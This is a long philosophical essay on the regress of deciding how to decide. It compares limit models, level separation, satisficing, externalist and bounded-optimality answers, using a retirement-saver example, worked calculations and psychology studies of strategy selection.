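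None of these guarantees the others. A pension adviser can represent the saver's problem in detail without facing it. A soap film stretched across a wire loop takes the shape with the smallest area, so an optimization problem describes it correctly, but the film neither faces nor represents anything. People also face problems they can't represent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Pollock's example of someone who makes 300 decisions in a week, each between two options. She has about 10^90 possible plans for the week, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. She could carry out any one of these plans, but nobody could list them all.

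Pollock's plans all belong to a base-level problem, in which ways of deliberating do not yet count as options. So if being unable to represent a problem meant not facing it, people would not face even the problem of planning their own week. Thorstad also notes that people may handle D2 without representing it, by attending to feelings that arise as they think, such as a sense that something is wrong.

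Lipman's limit problem can contain too many options for anyone to face. If the language is countable and procedures may run forever, new procedures keep appearing until ω₁, so there are uncountably many. English has only countably many finite descriptions. All but countably many of the procedures therefore lack one, and nobody could set out to follow a procedure that has no description.

A smaller hierarchy avoids this difficulty. Suppose the saver can follow only instructions of at most 100 characters, written with 30 different characters. She then has finitely many procedures, though their number is 148 digits long. If the theorist adds only procedures that she can follow, some finite level must add nothing new, and no later level will add anything either, so the hierarchy reaches a fixed point there. The problem at that level contains every way of deliberating that she has, as Lipman's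 argument requires, and constructing it takes no infinite ordinals. However, she still has some doubts that none of her procedures addresses. The argument also gives no useful estimate of how many levels there are.

### Predicting, advising and judging

A theorist who has the right limit problem for the saver and knows how each option looks to her can predict what she will do. It is less clear that the saver can learn anything from the model about what to do.

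We might use the model to advise the agent to take the option that looks best to her, but according to Lipman's premise she will do this anyway. If we instead advise her to take the option that really is best in the limit problem, she can't follow the advice unless she knows which option that is, and finding out was the original difficulty.

*Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* separates two principles that are easy to confuse here: that agents should optimize, and that theorists should find an optimizing description of every act that seems rational. Mongin regards the move from the first principle to the second as defensive and common in economics. Lipman's reply defends the theorist's principle, but it gives the saver no reason to think that she should optimize and no help in doing so.

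A standard might still apply to someone who cannot use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Beth, who sees a man pinned under a ten-ton truck. She can't lift the truck, so it seems wrong to say that she ought to. But Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argue that standards for belief can exceed human abilities. Suppose that a mother's evidence shows her son to be guilty of a crime, and that she is psychologically unable to assess it. Her evidence still supports believing that he is guilty. Similarly, the saver in the limit problem could have most reason to take the best option even if she cannot identify it.

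According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that Feldman and Conee's point extends from belief to action. Limit models also face a difficulty of their own. If a standard that the saver cannot use were good enough, D0's standard of saving the ideal sum would already suffice. Theorists added levels because that standard ignored the work of finding the sum. A limit model that ignores the work of finding its own best option has the same fault.

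### When higher levels cost more than they save

Rising costs can make higher levels of thought not worth pursuing, even though the agent still faces the problems at those levels. Suppose that one further level of thought would cost the saver $1 and save her at most $20, the next would cost $3 and save at most $10, and the one after that would cost $9 and save at most $5. The third isn't worth her while, but it remains among her options because she could still do it. Thorstad accepts that the rational response to a problem at the twelfth level may be to do nothing.

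Options that cost more than they save can be part of the limit problem without changing which option is best, as in the saver's original example. A theorist who stopped at D2 or D3 would then get the same answer with much less work, so high costs make most of the model unnecessary but don't make its answer wrong.

The objection is stronger if the saver lacks the higher-level options. Suppose the best option in some limit problem is a seventh-level procedure that only a trained logician could carry out. If the saver is not a logician, the model's recommendation is one she can't follow. Thorstad says that on many views people face only the first few levels, either because they cannot respond to reasons at higher levels or because any response there happens in the brain without their acting as rational agents. He allows that some Bayesians may think people face every level.

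### Mongin and the people who stop at a finite level

Mongin discusses a related defence of optimization that he heard in conversation with economists and philosophers. Its supporters agree that an optimizing agent should be reflectively coherent, meaning that its principle of choice gives the same advice when the agent also applies it to its own deliberation. But they think nobody can settle whether optimization passes this test at infinitely many levels, because people can reason through only finitely many. Beyond some level, people can't define the methods they would be choosing between, let alone the costs of those methods.

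Mongin first objects that this treats the levels as stages a person must go through. Even if they were, he adds, she might get through infinitely many in a finite time, because each could take less time than the one before. If the first took a minute and each later stage took half as long as the previous one, she would finish in two minutes. Mathematicians answer the ancient argument that a runner can never complete infinitely many parts of a course in the same way.

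The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't describe a bounded agent. The twentieth stage would have to take about a tenth of a millisecond, less than a nerve signal usually needs to cross from one cell to the next. Any minimum time per computation, however short, rules out such a schedule. The problems also get harder at later stages, so there is no reason to expect those stages to be quicker. And an agent that did finish would have no last stage from which to read its answer. If the levels alternated between recommending a large output and a small one, a firm that completed them all would still not know which to produce.

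Mongin next replies that the defence undermines itself. Its supporters make the case for optimization depend on reflective coherence, so if nobody can settle whether optimization is coherent, nobody can settle whether their defence succeeds. This is fair, but if the question is undecidable, critics cannot establish that optimization is incoherent either.

His most interesting argument is a dilemma for a theorist who assigns costs only up to some level *n*. If the theorist means that people optimize up to level *n* and then stop, they may not be optimizing when all the costs are included, and the theory is not really an optimizing theory. If the theorist means that people also optimize at the higher levels without being aware of it, the theory needs costs for those levels too. The theorist then faces the regress, even if the agent never did.

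The dilemma works against a theorist who thinks that people have several methods at level *n* + 1 and merely don't know what they cost. Those methods still take time, which an outsider could measure. But suppose that a person has only one way of choosing among her level-*n* methods, such as following a habit. The habit's cost can't affect which way is best, because she has no other. The theorist can then say that she optimizes at every level where she has a choice, without specifying costs at the other levels.

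Lipman would accept the other half of the dilemma. In his model, the agent perceives its options and their costs at every level, and he argues that the hierarchy still stops growing. Mongin's argument shows that Lipman is committed to those perceptions, but not that they lead to incoherence.

### How many levels people use

Psychologists have mainly studied the first two levels. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes decisions by rule of thumb as having two steps, selecting a rule and then applying it. Applying the rule belongs to D1 and selecting it to D2. According to Thorstad, D2 is the highest level for which there is good descriptive evidence in most contexts.

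In 1978 Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell proposed that people select a strategy by explicitly weighing its costs against its benefits. Lieder and Griffiths point out in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017) that a complete analysis of this kind would usually take much longer than using the most accurate strategy. It could also start a regress of reasoning about reasoning. Later theories replaced the analysis with learning from experience, and in most of them people learn which strategy works best on average.

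Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to predict how well each strategy will do on the particular problem in front of them:

predicted value of a strategy = predicted payoff − (value of time × predicted time).

The predicted payoff and time depend on features that a person can easily see. To test this, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort goes back and forth along the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, which is quick for short or nearly sorted lists. Merge sort builds longer and longer sorted pieces and is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. The participants then saw 18 new lists and said which method they would use for each, knowing they would have to sort one of them by the method they had chosen.

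Participants chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was better, but for only 30% of the long, nearly sorted lists and 27% of the short ones, where it was worse. Overall, 83% of participants chose merge sort more often when it was better than when it was worse. The model predicted 70.5%, and most rival models predicted that people would fail to adapt. The long lists had 49 to 64 numbers, while the longest practice list had 32, so the participants were not simply repeating what had worked on identical problems.

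Learning is much slower when people have to discover a strategy for themselves. He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, analysed an experiment in which participants had to find an unfamiliar way of planning that suited every task. The share of participants using it rose from 0.79% on the first trial to 28.57% after 120 trials. In some of the models of learning that He and Lieder compared, people work out after each step of planning what they could expect to earn if they stopped and acted immediately. These models best explained only about 9% of participants. This group earned less than the others and looked up an average of 0.43 pieces of information per task, compared with 1.70 for the others and 1.67 for the best strategy.

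Explicit deliberation about when to stop seems to have been rare, and people who did it tended to stop too early. But He and Lieder inferred this from clicks. All their models also learned the new strategy more slowly than people did, so the models leave out something about how people learn.

Other work suggests that people do some evaluation on the spot. In *Strategy selection in complex tasks through adaptive integration* (Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum, 2025), people played a video game in which they crossed a grid of moving coloured tiles under complicated rules about the order of colours. Players quickly found simplifying strategies, such as stepping only on red tiles, and changed them when the game changed. Their behaviour best fitted a model that combines learning with a limited amount of strategy evaluation that adapts to the circumstances. How much effort to spend evaluating strategies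 is a question for D3. If players adjust that effort, something settles the question, though it need not be more deliberation.

A neural network can settle such questions through training. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) note that a separate controller for thought invites a regress, because we would then have to explain how the controller decides. Their network instead uses the same circuits to take in information and to select what to think about next. Each "mental action", such as considering one of several snacks, carries a penalty, and training strengthens whatever leads to higher rewards after the penalties are subtracted.

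The network learned to distribute its attention much as people distribute their gaze. When choosing among three snacks, both soon stopped considering the worst one. In a planning task with a 15-second limit, both favoured promising routes, although people went back to the preceding point on a route more often than chance would predict and the network did not. Chen and colleagues thus have a working example of an agent that selects its own computations without another agent supervising it. But the network's rewards don't account for the resources used in training. An agent that had to account for them would also have to make a higher-level decision about how much to train.

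People can still reach D3, as the saver does if she wonders which colleague to ask about a pension adviser. But they usually seem to rely on learned habits to select a strategy, sometimes with a little deliberation. The evidence is about the levels people use, and they may face others that they never think about.

A formula can also fit people's choices even if they never calculate it. *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* applies a model in which people select the strategy that best balances payoff against mental effort. In the study, 60 younger and 62 older adults each made 105 choices between gambles. If mental effort became more taxing with age, we might expect older people to prefer simpler strategies, but they did not. Whatever explains their choices, the participants did not need to represent the model's trade-off to make them.

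### What an idealisation could still do

A limit problem that nobody can solve might still be useful to a bounded agent, just as a frictionless model is useful to physicists because they know roughly how much difference friction makes. The limit problem could set a standard to aim at, bound how much the agent loses by stopping early, or justify a shortcut. Each use needs a different result about approximation.

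To use the limit as a standard, we need to know that coming closer to it makes an agent better off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that people should approximate ideal reasoners, so that someone who checks more of her beliefs for consistency is more rational. But coming closer takes time, which can outweigh the benefit. In the example at the start of the hierarchy, guessing left the saver $300 worse off on average than the ideal sum would have, and the best plan in D2 left her $280 worse off. If working out that plan takes $25 worth of her time, she ends up $305 worse off, so she does worse than if she had guessed, despite considering more of the hierarchy. We would need a result showing that agents do better as they approach the ideal, even after subtracting the value of the time it takes.

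A standard that requires bounded agents to approximate an ideal would have to specify that ideal. Pollock denies that we can define optimality in a way that makes it reasonable to expect optimal plans to exist. If the limit problem has no best option, the standard can't be closeness to the best option. It could still require agents to choose an option whose value is within some amount of the highest value that the options approach.

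A bound on losses requires only an upper limit on what all the remaining levels could add, and such a limit can exist even if there is no best option. The saver could not improve on her plan in D2 by more than $280 at any level, because she would then be better off than if she knew the ideal sum for free.

Diminishing benefits alone do not provide such a bound. Suppose a theorist can show only that the first level above D2 adds at most $10, the second at most $5, and the nth at most $10/n. These maximums shrink towards zero, but their sum reaches about $52 after 100 levels and eventually exceeds any amount. If each maximum were half the one before, the total could never exceed $20. Thorstad observes that the benefits soon diminish, but a bound also requires knowing how fast they diminish. Even then, the bound would cover only the finite levels. A procedure that first appears at ω + 1 might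 be much better than anything below it, unless value is continuous at the limit.

Lipman's theorem gives no such bound, because it proves that a fixed point exists without showing how close any earlier level comes to it. The contraction theorems for hierarchies of preferences do give a rate, since each level shrinks the remaining differences by a known factor. But those differences are between preferences, and a bounded agent needs to know how much money or time it would lose by stopping.

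The most promising use is to justify a shortcut, because the theorist can do the demanding calculation and give the agent the result. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* defines the best heuristic as the one that best balances the expected quality of the decision against the expected effort of reaching it, and uses this definition to select heuristics to teach. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* reports calculations of this kind alongside an experiment with more than 2,300 participants. The calculations produced two familiar strategies. One is take-the-best, which means deciding by the most important consideration that separates the options. The other is to weigh every consideration and add up the results.

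These calculations include the effort of using a heuristic but not the effort of working out which heuristic to use. They therefore identify good options in D1, not in the limit. To justify a shortcut by the limit, a theorist would have to show that no higher level could improve on it by more than some acceptable amount. The agent would also need an easy way to recognise when the shortcut applies. People in the sorting experiment had one, because they could see at a glance how long a list was and roughly what order it was in. A saver can't tell so easily whether the spreadsheet suits her.

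## Stopping at a finite level

People usually stop deliberating after a level or two, and several philosophers have tried to explain how this can be rational without first establishing where the hierarchy leads. An explanation has to do more than describe where people stop, because they can stop too early or too late. It also can't depend on a further decision about whether to stop, or the regress will start again.

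### Settling for a satisfactory option

Thorstad discusses Jon Elster's view, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), that it is fully rational for an agent to stop deliberating at some level and act, choosing by satisficing. This answer is attractive because the demand for the best option seems to drive the regress. An agent can hardly be sure it has the best option until it has considered every way of looking for one, but it may recognise a satisfactory option straight away.

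Thorstad objects that an agent who acts without deliberating has no guarantee of acting satisfactorily. Satisficing also requires an aspiration level, a way of adjusting that level as evidence comes in, and an order in which to examine the options. People can and often do deliberate about all of these.

An invented example shows how much the aspiration level can matter. The saver is looking for a pension account. Each account is worth between $0 and $100 to her, with every value in that range equally likely, and checking one takes $2 worth of her time. If she accepts the first account worth at least *a* dollars, her average gain after subtracting the cost of checking is

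(100 + *a*)/2 − 200/(100 − *a*).

The best aspiration is $80, which gives her an average gain of $80. An aspiration of $50 gives her $71. With an aspiration of $98 she loses $1 on average, because she has to check about 50 accounts to find one that is good enough.

Elster could reply that the aspiration level also only has to be satisfactory. Any aspiration from $60 to $90 gives the saver at least $75, so if her usual standard falls in that range, she can apply it without thinking and do nearly as well as possible. The reply is good, but it depends on the cost of checking. If each check cost $20, an aspiration of $90 would lose her $105 on average, and the best aspiration would be about $37. We still need to explain why she may rely on her usual standard without finding out whether it suits her circumstances.

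Satisficing can also be a standard for judging acts instead of a method of choosing them. The philosopher Michael Slote proposed in 1984 that an act is right if it is good enough. On this view, a shopper choosing among artisanal vinegars acts rightly by taking any decent, affordable bottle. This would end the regress at D0, since whether a bottle is good enough doesn't depend on how she chose it. But Slote also considers a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could have got more without extra delay or uncertainty, and his standard permits this. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational, since the woman could at least give the extra to charity.

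Conlisk had a different reason for stopping. He thought that by the third or fourth application of F, which adds the cost of deliberating, the problems have become too convoluted to matter. Weatherson (2024) replies in *Ties* that a problem can be convoluted to state and still have serious consequences. It is also unclear why a theorist should stop at F(F(P)) and treat the agent as solving that problem, which may be harder than P.

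### Thinking until it is time to choose

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman proposed that people should go as far up the hierarchy of uncertainty about principles as they can, then maximize expected value at the highest level they can reach. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, objects that this is much too demanding. Though the hierarchy is about principles, the objection is about the effort that thinking takes.

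In one of Harris's examples, Baxter is walking to an important meeting, exactly on time, when he sees a five-cent piece on the ground. Picking it up would take perhaps two seconds, which amounts to $90 an hour, but would also distract him. It isn't obvious what he should do, but he clearly shouldn't sit down and reason about it until he is exhausted and late. In another example, a child is drowning in a shallow river and will die if the only person nearby stops to reason as far as he can. Harris makes the same complaint about convergence theorems, since Baxter has no time to calculate the limit of an infinite sequence either.

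Harris's alternative is "when forced, do your best". Every choice is forced, because at each moment a person must either decide now or go on deliberating. Deliberating is therefore one of the options, and how long a person should deliberate depends on the situation. An official who sets environmental policy for several generations should think for a long time, and Baxter should hardly think at all.

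D1 came from adding deliberation to the options in D0, so the principle has to avoid repeating that step. If Baxter had to work out whether another minute's thought would be worthwhile, he would be deliberating about deliberation. The principle ends the regress if "best" means what seems best to him without further thought, as in Lipman's model. But a person can badly misjudge the value of thinking, and following the principle would then make her stop too early. Harris also accepts that another regress may arise for someone who doubts the principle, though rival answers face the same difficulty.

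### Methods that nobody has chosen

Smith (1991) asks in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide* whether there is a regress problem at all. The answer depends on what a rational choice requires. If a choice is rational only when the agent has rationally chosen the method behind it, she faces an endless series of choices, because choosing a method is also a choice. The series can end if it can be rational to use a method that nobody has chosen.

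Lin defends a view of the second kind and compares the regress to an older one about justified belief. A belief seems to need another belief to support it, which needs support in turn. Philosophers have given three main answers:

- Infinitists accept an endless chain of support. They add that a person doesn't have to go through the whole chain, as long as the relations of support hold.
- Foundationalists think the chain ends at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs.
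- Coherentists reject the picture of a chain. For them, a belief is justified by belonging to a set of beliefs that fit together.

The answers to the regress of decisions resemble the answers to the regress of justification in epistemology. Limit models resemble infinitism, since the levels exist whether or not the agent goes through them. Mongin's requirement of reflective coherence resembles coherentism. An answer that stops at a finite level resembles foundationalism, and its defenders have to explain why the last method needs no further method to support it.

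Lin's explanation is externalist, meaning that it allows facts outside the agent's mind to affect whether a choice is rational. According to the theory of adaptive rationality, which Gerd Gigerenzer and others developed, these facts include how well a method suits the environment in which the agent uses it. Internalists hold that only what is in the agent's mind matters. Standard Bayesian theory is usually internalist, because it requires only that the agent's beliefs, desires and choices fit together.

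On this view, the saver can rationally repeat last year's figure if that habit works well in circumstances like hers. She doesn't have to show that it does, so she needs no further level of deliberation. The same applies to other simple methods, including satisficing, and could supply what Elster's answer lacks. Whether or not she has worked it out, an aspiration of $90 is sensible when each check costs $2 but poor when each costs $20.

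Internalists will object that two people with the same beliefs and desires can then differ in rationality. Suppose two savers in different countries both repeat last year's figure. Prices are stable in one country but have just begun to rise quickly in the other. If neither saver has any sign of the change, it seems odd that only one of them is rational. An externalist could reply that every theory must eventually apply some standard the agent hasn't chosen, as Tarsney argues about principles of choice. That is a reason to accept some external standard, but not necessarily one that depends on a price change the saver couldn't have known about.

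Whether a habit is adaptively rational also depends on the circumstances over which we judge it. Repeating last year's figure may work well for a saver in most years but badly in a year when she has lost her job. We can't use adaptive rationality to determine whether she should have stopped in that year until we specify the range of cases to consider.

### Judging each level by its own options

Thorstad's level separation explains why deliberation can stop by applying a maximizing standard separately at each level, without relying on a method's fitness for its surroundings. Saving a sum is rational if no other sum has a higher expected utility, and using the spreadsheet is rational if no other way of deliberating has a higher expected utility. The day spent on the spreadsheet affects the second comparison but not the first.

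On this account, it is rational for the saver to do no third-order thinking if none of the third-order thinking she could do would be worth the time and effort. This can be true even if she has never considered the question, and it doesn't depend on whether any fourth-order thinking was rational. Each standard applies directly, so the rationality of one level doesn't have to come from the level above.

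The retirement example shows what follows when the levels disagree. Suppose the saver's records imply that $7,000 has the highest expected utility, but she hasn't done the calculation and would guess $6,000. As before, her average loss is $300 if she guesses, $310 if she uses the spreadsheet, and $280 if she first finds out whether the spreadsheet suits her. Judged separately, the rational options are then as follows:

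| Question | Rational option |
|---|---|
| How much should she save? | $7,000 |
| Should she guess or use the spreadsheet? | Guess |
| Should she first find out whether the spreadsheet suits her? | Yes |

She can't follow all of this advice. If she guesses now, she saves the wrong sum and never finds out whether the spreadsheet suits her.

Thorstad gives no rule for ranking the levels. One natural rule is to start at the highest level where the agent has options and work down. She would check the spreadsheet, use the result to choose a method, and save the sum that method gave. This seems sensible, and it gives her the best plan from D2. But the rule works only if there is a highest level. If people have options at every level, as some Bayesians may think, she would have no level to start from.

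Another response is that the standards are meant for judging acts, not as instructions for choosing them. Thorstad distinguishes a standard of correctness from a method of meeting it, and accepts that calculating expected utilities is often a bad method. "Save $7,000" is then a judgement about the act, and it can be right even if finding the sum would have taken the saver more effort than it was worth. This removes the contradiction but gives her no advice on how to decide.

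As part of level separation, Thorstad also claims that theorists should usually pay at least as much attention to procedures as to acts. The example is the mother who, because more urgent problems occupied her attention, took out a loan she couldn't repay. Suppose it is unjust for people to lose their homes unless this results from their own irrational choices. Her eviction is then fair if the relevant choice is the loan, but unjust if it is how she divided her attention, which was rational. The level that matters here depends on the purpose of the judgement, so there may be no general ranking of the levels.

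Level separation does well on Thorstad's three demands for a solution to the regress. It identifies the problems the saver faces as all those in which she has options as a rational agent, and it doesn't require her to represent them in a complicated way. The remaining demand, that a rational option exists, is harder to meet. Because level separation never combines the levels, it avoids the case in which every finite level has a best option but the limit has none. But a single level can also lack a best option, as when one more computation would always be slightly better. Thorstad mentions that one could respond to such cases by dropping the maximizing standard when there is no maximum, or by keeping it and accepting that nothing the agent can do is fully rational.

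Level separation explains what makes stopping rational. But on this view, a theorist does not need to find one complete decision problem that includes all the others, which is what limit models were designed to provide. Level separation therefore gives no single answer to the question "what should I do now, given everything I could do, including thinking?"

### Following the best procedure without finding it

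Weatherson does offer a single standard. A person acts rationally if she follows the procedure that is best once we count the time and effort that deliberating takes. She doesn't have to calculate that it is best, or follow it for that reason, so she has no higher-order problem to solve.

The main example is David, who is buying chickpeas, milk and eggs. He takes the nearest can of chickpeas that isn't obviously damaged, checks the date on the milk, which is in large print, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. Another can might be slightly safer, but finding it would take more effort than the difference is worth. Checking the eggs is worthwhile because it is easy and sometimes reveals a problem. The economist Miles Kimball suggested that someone might spend an afternoon deciding how carefully to shop on many future trips. Weatherson thinks the afternoon would be better spent on other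 things. David is rational if he simply shops the way he would have decided to.

Weatherson develops another of Kimball's suggestions, that people optimize within a simplified model of their situation. In David's model, undamaged cans are safe. He knows this isn't always true, but he can ignore the exceptions until he has a reason to consider them. Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, similarly treats analyzing a decision as defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands unless a further consideration defeats it. If this is right, the mere possibility of more analysis doesn't make it irrational to act on the analysis so far.

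Weatherson argues that finite creatures must follow some rules without consulting further rules about how to follow them. This supports stopping somewhere, but not at any particular point. To explain why the cost of deliberating should count only once, Weatherson adapts Conlisk's thought experiment about economists from Mars. The Martians assume that everyone can observe everything but has limited ability to calculate. When a human economist suggests allowing for missing information, the Martians object that this starts a regress. An agent with limited information may not know exactly what information she has, so she would have to choose under uncertainty about her own uncertainty, and so on.

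Most economists would not accept this as an objection to expected utility theory. They would say that a person should maximize expected utility given the beliefs and preferences she actually has, even if she isn't sure what they are. Weatherson proposes to treat limits on calculation the same way. Suppose someone will receive a prize for correctly stating whether a complicated formula is a logical truth, and can pay a small fee to have a computer tell her. If calculation took no time or effort, her best option would be to state the right answer immediately, but if she can't work it out, her best option is to pay the fee.

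The comparison is persuasive, but it leaves open which procedures we should compare. In the retirement example, guessing is the best procedure in D1, but checking the spreadsheet first, which is outside D1, is better. If the standard covers only the procedures in D1, it selects guessing even though the saver has a better plan. If it covers everything she could do, it selects the better plan, but the decision problem then includes procedures from every level she can use. That problem is close to the one limit models describe, and we need some assurance that it has a best option.

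### Choosing the program from outside

Weatherson also appeals to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who approached rationality by asking how we would program a machine that had to cope with known limitations. In 1995 Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a precise version of this idea, called bounded optimality. Let *M* be a machine, *E* a class of environments with a probability for each, and *U* a utility function. The value of a program is the expected utility of what *M* does in *E* when it runs that program, including the effects of any delay. A program is bounded optimal if

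value of the program on *M* in *E* ≥ value of every other program that *M* can run.

The candidates include a program that acts at once, one that calculates first, and one that decides how long to calculate. If we treat the saver's three plans as programs, checking the spreadsheet first has the highest value, and we don't need to assign the plans to levels.

A best program must also exist if the machine has finite space for programs. With room for 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, or about 10³⁰¹. If each program has a definite value, a finite number of them cannot form an endless series of ever better ones, though such a series is possible at Lipman's fixed point.

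The best program is hard to find, and it may change with small details of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some fixed number *k*, the program running on a machine *k* times as fast would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments.

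Suppose an agent has to act at a deadline it doesn't know in advance, and a longer calculation always gives an answer at least as good as a shorter one. The agent can avoid deliberating about how long to think by running calculations of 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, and using the latest completed answer when the deadline arrives. At any deadline after the first second, the last completed calculation will have taken more than a quarter of the time available. On a machine four times as fast, the agent would therefore do at least as well as one on the original machine that had known the deadline and spent all its time on a single calculation.

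The designer still has to find a good program. Nobody can test 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so the designer must decide how long to search and by what method, which also takes thought. *Proto Regress Argument Schemas* (Wieland, 2010) describes a general pattern for such regresses, in which a solution works only if one first solves a similar problem. Bounded optimality would fit this pattern if it required the designer to choose the program rationally, but its definition has no such condition, so a program found by luck can still be the best one for its machine.

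So the regress returns for a designer who tries to achieve bounded optimality, but not for bounded optimality as a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction in discussing F. H. Bradley's regress. Suppose we explain what it is for an apple to be red by saying that the apple is bound to the property of redness. "Bound to redness" also describes the apple, so we seem to need a further explanation, and so on. The regress is fatal if we want to explain such descriptions to someone who understands none of them. It may be harmless if we only want to know what in the world makes them true, since the same fact about the apple could do so for all of them.

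Moving the problem to a designer can also make it less important in practice. Suppose another month of work would cost $10,000 and improve each decision by 5 cents. The work would pay for itself if the program made more than 200,000 decisions. The designer still has to estimate the improvement beforehand, but a mistake in that estimate costs very little per decision when the program makes millions of decisions. A saver who makes one unusual decision can't spread the cost this way, unless she can use a method that someone else has already designed and tested.

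Bounded optimality also gives little guidance to an agent whose program isn't the best. A person can't look through all the programs her brain could run and install a better one. And a program that is best over a class of environments may act badly in one of them, and the definition leaves open whether that act is irrational.

### What stopping gives up

Limit models are meant to compare all the agent's options in a single problem, and convergence theorems are meant to show that deliberating at a higher level would not change the choice. Answers that stop at a finite level give up at least some of this assurance, though not all for the same reason.

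| Answer | Where it stops | What justifies the stop | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | At whatever level the agent decides to act | The option is satisfactory | Assurance that the aspiration level is sensible |
| Harris | When acting now seems better than thinking more | Every choice is forced | Protection against misjudging the value of thought |
| Lin | At a method the agent need not have chosen | The method suits its environment | A standard that depends only on the agent's own mind |
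| Thorstad | At the last level where the agent has options | Each level has its own standard | A single recommendation when levels disagree |
| Weatherson | At the problem that counts the cost of deliberating once | The agent follows the best procedure, knowingly or not | A clear boundary around the procedures to compare |
| Russell and Subramanian | At the choice of a program, outside the agent | No other program does better on that machine | Advice for an agent with a worse program |

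Bounded optimality comes closest to fulfilling the first promise because it compares every program the machine can run. It fulfills the second only in the sense that the machine has no further programs to consider. A designer with a larger machine might find that a different choice was best.

How much the lost assurance matters depends on what the higher levels contain. In the retirement example, a saver who stops at D1 and guesses is only $20 worse off on average than one who uses the best plan in D2. That loss may be acceptable, but she would have to look at D2 to learn that it was this small, unless a theorist had already found a bound on what the higher levels could add.
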